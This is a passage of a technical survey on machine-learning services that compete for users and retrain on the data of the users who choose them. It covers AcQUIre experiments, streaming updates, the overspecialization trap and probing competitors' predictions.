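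Bose and colleagues tested AcQUIre on commute times in 2021 census data, with 7,025 subpopulations defined by area. They compared it with picking subpopulations at random, with a greedy rule that always picks the worst served, and with a noisy version of that rule. The greedy rules did well with fewer than ten services, but random choice overtook them as the number grew. AcQUIre and its fair version did best on both average loss and the loss of the worst-served racial group. Worst-group loss improved over the baseline by at least 15% for groups defined by sex, over a wide range of numbers of services, and by 7% to 26% for racial groups. The fair version gave every demographic group a lower loss than random choice adjusted for group size.

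The second test used ten million movie ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The researchers divided viewers into 1,000 subpopulations with similar tastes, let half of each subpopulation interact with the provider, and measured prediction error on the other half. AcQUIre again did best overall. On both datasets, services that started from AcQUIre also settled faster and at a lower total loss after retraining, including when users switched by multiplicative weights. This is good evidence that the starting point matters with realistic data, although the users' choices were simulated in this test too. AcQUIre also worked about as well with a neural network, even though that violates the proof's assumptions.

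All of this assumes that one provider designs all the services. Bose and colleagues give the example of Netflix, whose home page has rows of suggestions from different models, 1,300 of them by their account. They suggest that independent providers could also coordinate, on their own or with a social planner's help. But rivals may not want the outcome with the lowest total risk. In the three-group example, that outcome gives one service 90% of all usage and the other 10%, whereas the worse partition divides usage 45 to 55. A firm that wants many users would rather serve the groups at 1 and 5 together than specialize in the small group. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) centers on such motives, modeling firms that compete for market share. In that model, competition improves users' welfare, but firms try to secure exclusive access to parts of the user population and compete for the larger parts.

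## What a service loses by learning only from its own users

In the basic model, each service retrains on the exact average loss of all its current users. Many real services instead adjust their models after each interaction, using only one user's data. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, Su and Dean (2024) ask whether a market of such services still settles.

### One user at a time

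Each round, a user drawn at random from the population chooses a service. With probability $1-\zeta$, the user picks the service with the lowest loss for them. Otherwise, they pick one at random, perhaps from haste or lack of information. Only the chosen service receives the user's data and updates, taking one gradient step to lower its loss on that user.

An update based on a single user can raise total risk. Suppose a service announces 0.5, half its users want 0 and half want 1, and its loss for each user is the squared distance between the announced value and the one the user wants. Its average loss is 0.25, the lowest possible. If a user who wants 1 arrives and the step size is 0.1, the service moves to 0.6 and its average loss rises to 0.26. The earlier proof that total risk never rises assumes that every update is risk-reducing, so it does not apply here. Dean and colleagues had left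 for future work the case where updates reduce risk only on average.

Su and Dean show that reducing risk on average is enough. For their users, with $m$ services, total risk is

$$f(\Theta)=(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j}\ell(z,\theta_j)\Big]+\frac{\zeta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z,\theta_j)\big]$$

where $\ell(z,\theta_j)$ is the loss of service $j$'s model on a user with data $z$. The difficulty is that a change in one model also changes who chooses it. But the users who switch after a tiny change were almost indifferent between two services, so their switching has no first-order effect on $f$. The average step of each service therefore points in exactly the direction that lowers $f$ fastest, even though no service knows its rivals' models or the population.

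The remaining problem is the noise from individual users. If the losses are smooth, the expected value of $f$ after a round satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\Theta^{t+1})\big]\le f(\Theta^t)-\eta_t\,\|\nabla f(\Theta^t)\|^2+c\,\eta_t^2$$

for some constant $c$. The middle term is the average progress and the last is the possible damage from overshooting. Su and Dean let the step size $\eta_t$ shrink in proportion to $1/t$. The squares of these steps have a finite sum, so the total damage is limited. The steps themselves have an infinite sum, so if the gradient stayed large, $f$ would fall below zero, which is impossible for a loss. With probability one, $f$ therefore settles and the models approach the set of stationary points, where the gradient is zero.

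A point with zero gradient can be a local optimum, as Su and Dean describe these points, or a saddle point, from which some small changes would still lower the loss. The proof requires that few users are nearly indifferent between services. It does not cover users who spread their choices among services smoothly according to loss, because the right step for one service would then depend on its rivals' losses, which it cannot observe. In a simulation with such users, the services settled anyway.

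### Better for their own users, worse for everyone else

Su and Dean tested the method on movie ratings from MovieLens and on 2018 census data from Alabama, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. They compared it with a "full information" market in which every service trains on every user. On both datasets, when users mostly chose well, total risk was lower without data sharing, because services that all train on the same data cannot specialize. When users mostly chose at random, sharing was better.

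The researchers also used the census data to measure accuracy with two, four and six services when users always chose the best one. With more services, each was more accurate on its own users but less accurate on the whole population. Accuracy on the whole population also fell as training went on. In one test where one choice in ten was random, going from two services to four lowered accuracy on the services' own users, perhaps because each service had less data. The original pattern returned when the researchers increased training time in proportion to the number of services.

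Each service's high accuracy on its own users comes partly from how the simulation models choice. People pick the service with the lowest loss given their true employment status, as if they could check every prediction first. If one service predicted that everyone has a job and another that nobody does, each would be right about all of its own users, although neither had learned anything about employment. Listeners can perhaps judge a playlist this way, but a patient usually can't tell in advance which of two diagnoses is correct. The fall in whole-population accuracy does not have this problem, because each model is also tested on people who did not choose it.

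### The overspecialization trap

Narang, Dean, Ratliff and Fazel make this second measure their main concern. Narang and colleagues published their results in August 2026 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They define the full-population risk of a model as its average loss over all users, including those who never use it:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

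Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of the whole population. As in Su and Dean's model, services learn from one user at a time. With probability $\tau$, a user goes to a service they prefer for fixed reasons, such as habit, brand loyalty or where their friends are, instead of choosing at random as in that model. Otherwise the user picks the service with the lowest loss.

A service that fits its present users closely may become worse for other people, who then avoid it, so it never gets the data it would need to improve for them. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialization trap, and they prove in Theorem 2 that it can be arbitrarily severe. For any $\tau\ge 1/2$, any small risk $\varepsilon$ and any larger risk $\Gamma$, there is a market in which some model has a full-population risk of at most $\varepsilon$, yet the services converge to a unique state in which at least one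 has a full-population risk of at least $\Gamma$.

The proof uses two groups and two services, each preferred by one group. A user has a feature $x$ and an outcome $y$, and services predict $y$ as $\theta x$. In the small group $y=Cx$, and in the large group $y=-x$. Suppose the small group is 1% of the population, $C=9$, and $x$ has mean zero and variance one. Each service ends up fitting its own group perfectly, at $\theta=9$ and $\theta=-1$. The small group's service has a full-population risk of 99, whereas the best single model, at $\theta=-0.9$, has a risk of 0.99. But this service is the only one that serves the small group well, and switching it to the best single model would raise its users' loss from 0 to 98.

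The condition on $\tau$ rules out a swap in which each group's quality shoppers use the service preferred by the other group. If more than half of all choices follow loyalty, a service's loyal users keep its model closer to their own group's needs than the rival model is, so shoppers from that group come back. If less than half do, the shoppers can outweigh the loyal users and the swap can persist. The outcome then depends on the starting point, so the proof no longer gives a single answer. At exactly one half, the swap would make the two services identical and leave shoppers indifferent, so the proof requires $\tau$ to be strictly greater than $1/2$.

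The theorem also holds at $\tau=1$, when nobody chooses a service for its quality and there is no feedback loop. A service with a fixed, unrepresentative clientele then learns a model suited to that clientele. The theorem establishes that the problem remains when users make some of their choices based on quality. Simulations with $\tau=0.3$ give better evidence that it persists when quality drives most choices. In one simulation using census data, the worst service reached about 47% accuracy on the whole population, compared with about 79% for a model trained on everyone.

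### Who bears the cost

This is consistent with the earlier finding that sorting can improve welfare. Suppose services predict a user's activity next month, $y$, as $\theta$ times the user's activity this month, $x$. Half the users are light, with $x=0.1$ and $y=0.2$, and the other half are heavy, with $x=10$ and $y=10$. Service A uses $\theta=2$ and has all the light users, while service B uses $\theta=1$ and has all the heavy users.

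| | Loss for light users | Loss for heavy users | Full-population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A, $\theta=2$ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Service B, $\theta=1$ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

Every user has zero loss at the service they use, so total risk is zero and welfare is as high as it can be. But service A has a full-population risk of 50, ten thousand times that of service B. Total risk measures the loss users experience, while full-population risk measures the loss they would experience if everyone had to use the same service. As long as heavy users can and do stay with B, A's poor model for them harms no one.

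A service's poor performance for non-users starts to matter when they can no longer choose another service. If B closed, heavy users would have a loss of 100 at A until A retrained, whereas light users would have a loss of only 0.01 at B if A closed. Even while both are open, heavy users have no good alternative to B, so B could let its service get much worse before they left. Learning only from its own users may also hurt a service that wants to expand, since it has no data on the people it hopes to attract.

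People who choose at random also get the bad model, but they supply the data it is missing. If one choice in ten is random, 5% of heavy users' visits go to A. When A retrains on this mix, its large errors on heavy users move it to about $\theta=1.002$. Its full-population risk falls to about 0.005, and its light users' loss rises from 0 to 0.01. The same share of random choices was not enough in Su and Dean's census test, where the services still got worse on the whole population.

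Making every service better for the general public can also leave users worse off. In *Competition over data*, Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022) simulated 18 competing predictors that could buy data by offering discounts to users whose cases they were unsure about. On all seven datasets, the predictors' average accuracy rose as their budgets grew. In one setting with hand-posture data, it rose from 0.405 with no purchases to 0.464 with up to 400 purchases each. But the accuracy users got from the predictors they chose mostly fell, in one setting with insurance data from 0.875 to 0.814. Buying data made the predictors more alike, so a user for whom one predictor was wrong was less likely to find another that was right.

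### Learning from other services' predictions

Narang and colleagues propose that a service escape the trap by *probing*, which means training partly on other services' predictions. A streaming platform could open an account with a competitor and record its recommendations, for example. The procedure has two stages, and the first happens only once:

1. The service draws $n$ user descriptions from the whole population. It knows these people's features, such as age or past activity, but not the outcomes it wants to predict.
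2. For each description, it asks one or more other services for their predictions and stores the median as a substitute label.
3. It then resumes normal operation and takes a gradient step whenever a user chooses it.
4. In every round, whether or not a user has chosen it, it also takes a step on one randomly selected stored example. A weight $p$ sets the size of this step relative to a step on a real user.

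The services still converge, by much the same argument as before, but to models that balance their own users against the stored examples. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the substitute labels are. Let $B$ be an upper limit on their average squared error, and $\varepsilon$ the full-population risk of the best single model. Narang and colleagues prove useful limits in four situations.

| Situation | What the service needs to know | What must be true of the others | Whom it asks | $B$ |
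|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good majority | Nothing | More than half are close to the best single model | Everyone | $2\varepsilon+2R^2r^2$ |
| Market leader | Which service leads | The leader has full-population risk of at most $\xi$ | The leader | $\xi$ |
| Partial knowledge | A suitable subset of services | More than half of the subset are close to the best single model | The subset | $2\varepsilon+2R^2r^2$ |
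| Known preferences | Which service each user prefers | Each has fitted the users who prefer it | The user's preferred service | $\varepsilon$ |

Here $r$ is how far a "close" model may be from the best one, and $R$ is the largest possible size of a user's feature vector. (The paper's summary of these limits leaves out the factor 2 before $R^2r^2$, but its proof includes it.) When a service queries several others, it uses the median because the median stays within the range of the good predictions as long as only a minority are bad. When preferences are known, the probing service can combine predictions from specialists, querying each only about its own kind of user, so none of them has to predict well for everyone.

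For squared loss, the full-population risk of a probing service's final model $\tilde\theta$ is, with high probability, at most

$$\mathcal{R}(\tilde\theta)\le 6B+\Big(4+\frac{2}{p}\Big)\varepsilon+\lambda\|\theta^\star\|^2+\frac{C}{\sqrt n}$$

The first term comes from errors in the substitute labels. The second reflects the error of even the best single model, $\theta^\star$, and grows if the service gives probing little weight. The third comes from a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, that keeps the model's parameters small. The last comes from having only $n$ stored examples. Its factor $C$ grows as $\lambda$ shrinks, so a weaker penalty requires more queries.

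If the service knows users' preferences and sets $p=1$, the first two terms add up to $12\varepsilon$. For service A in the example with light and heavy users, that is about 0.06, compared with its original risk of 50. The guarantee gives only a loose upper bound, but there is no upper bound without probing.

This result is much less reassuring when no single model suits everyone, because $\varepsilon$ is then large. In the market with optima at 0, 1 and 5, the best single number is 0.95, and $\varepsilon$ is 2.05. Suppose the services start in the better partition, at 0.5 and 5, and both probe with $p=1$ and known preferences. With no penalty on parameters, they settle at about 0.74 and 1.32. The full-population risk of the service that started at 5 falls from 18.5 to 2.2. But the loss for the group at 5 rises from 0 to 13.6, and total risk rises from 0.225 to 1.63. The small group's service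 moves so far because it takes a probing step in every round, while its own users account for only a tenth of all visits. A service meant for a minority should therefore be wary of probing, or at least give it a low weight.

### Tests of probing

Narang and colleagues tested probing on MovieLens ratings and Alabama census data, with five services each, and on Amazon reviews, with nine services that classified reviews as favourable or not. In the main test, one service probed and knew users' preferences, and loyalty governed 70% of choices. On the census data, that service's accuracy across the whole population rose from about 60% without probing to about 78% at $p=0.8$, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everyone. On MovieLens, its mean squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. Asking a market leader or taking the median of all services also closed most of the gap with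 the model trained on everyone.

Probing needed few queries. On the census data, accuracy was about 68% with five stored examples, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100, from a population of more than 38,000. Probing still helped when the service sometimes asked a random competitor instead of the one a user preferred. When two services probed at once, both improved and the others changed little.

These large gains are in performance across the full population. They do not show whether the probing service's own users were better or worse off, which is the question in the three-group example. The users' preferences were also simulated. For the census and MovieLens data, the researchers grouped people with similar features into clusters and assigned each cluster to a service. For Amazon, they assigned each product category to a service. Real preferences may match these groupings only loosely, and a service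 would have to estimate them.

The theory covers only linear models with convex losses, and it assumes that a service can draw descriptions from the whole population, including people it has never served. In a test on census data with small neural networks, services again overspecialized and probing again helped. This is encouraging but provides little evidence about much larger models.

The probing service queries its competitors only once, before it starts learning. Narang and colleagues chose this partly because it resembles how some developers train a language model on another model's answers. Alpaca, for instance, learned from text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If services kept querying one another while all of them were changing, they could copy each other's mistakes. Narang and colleagues warn that this might cause instability similar to model collapse, the deterioration of models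 trained repeatedly on generated data. They leave it to future work to determine when continuous probing would converge.
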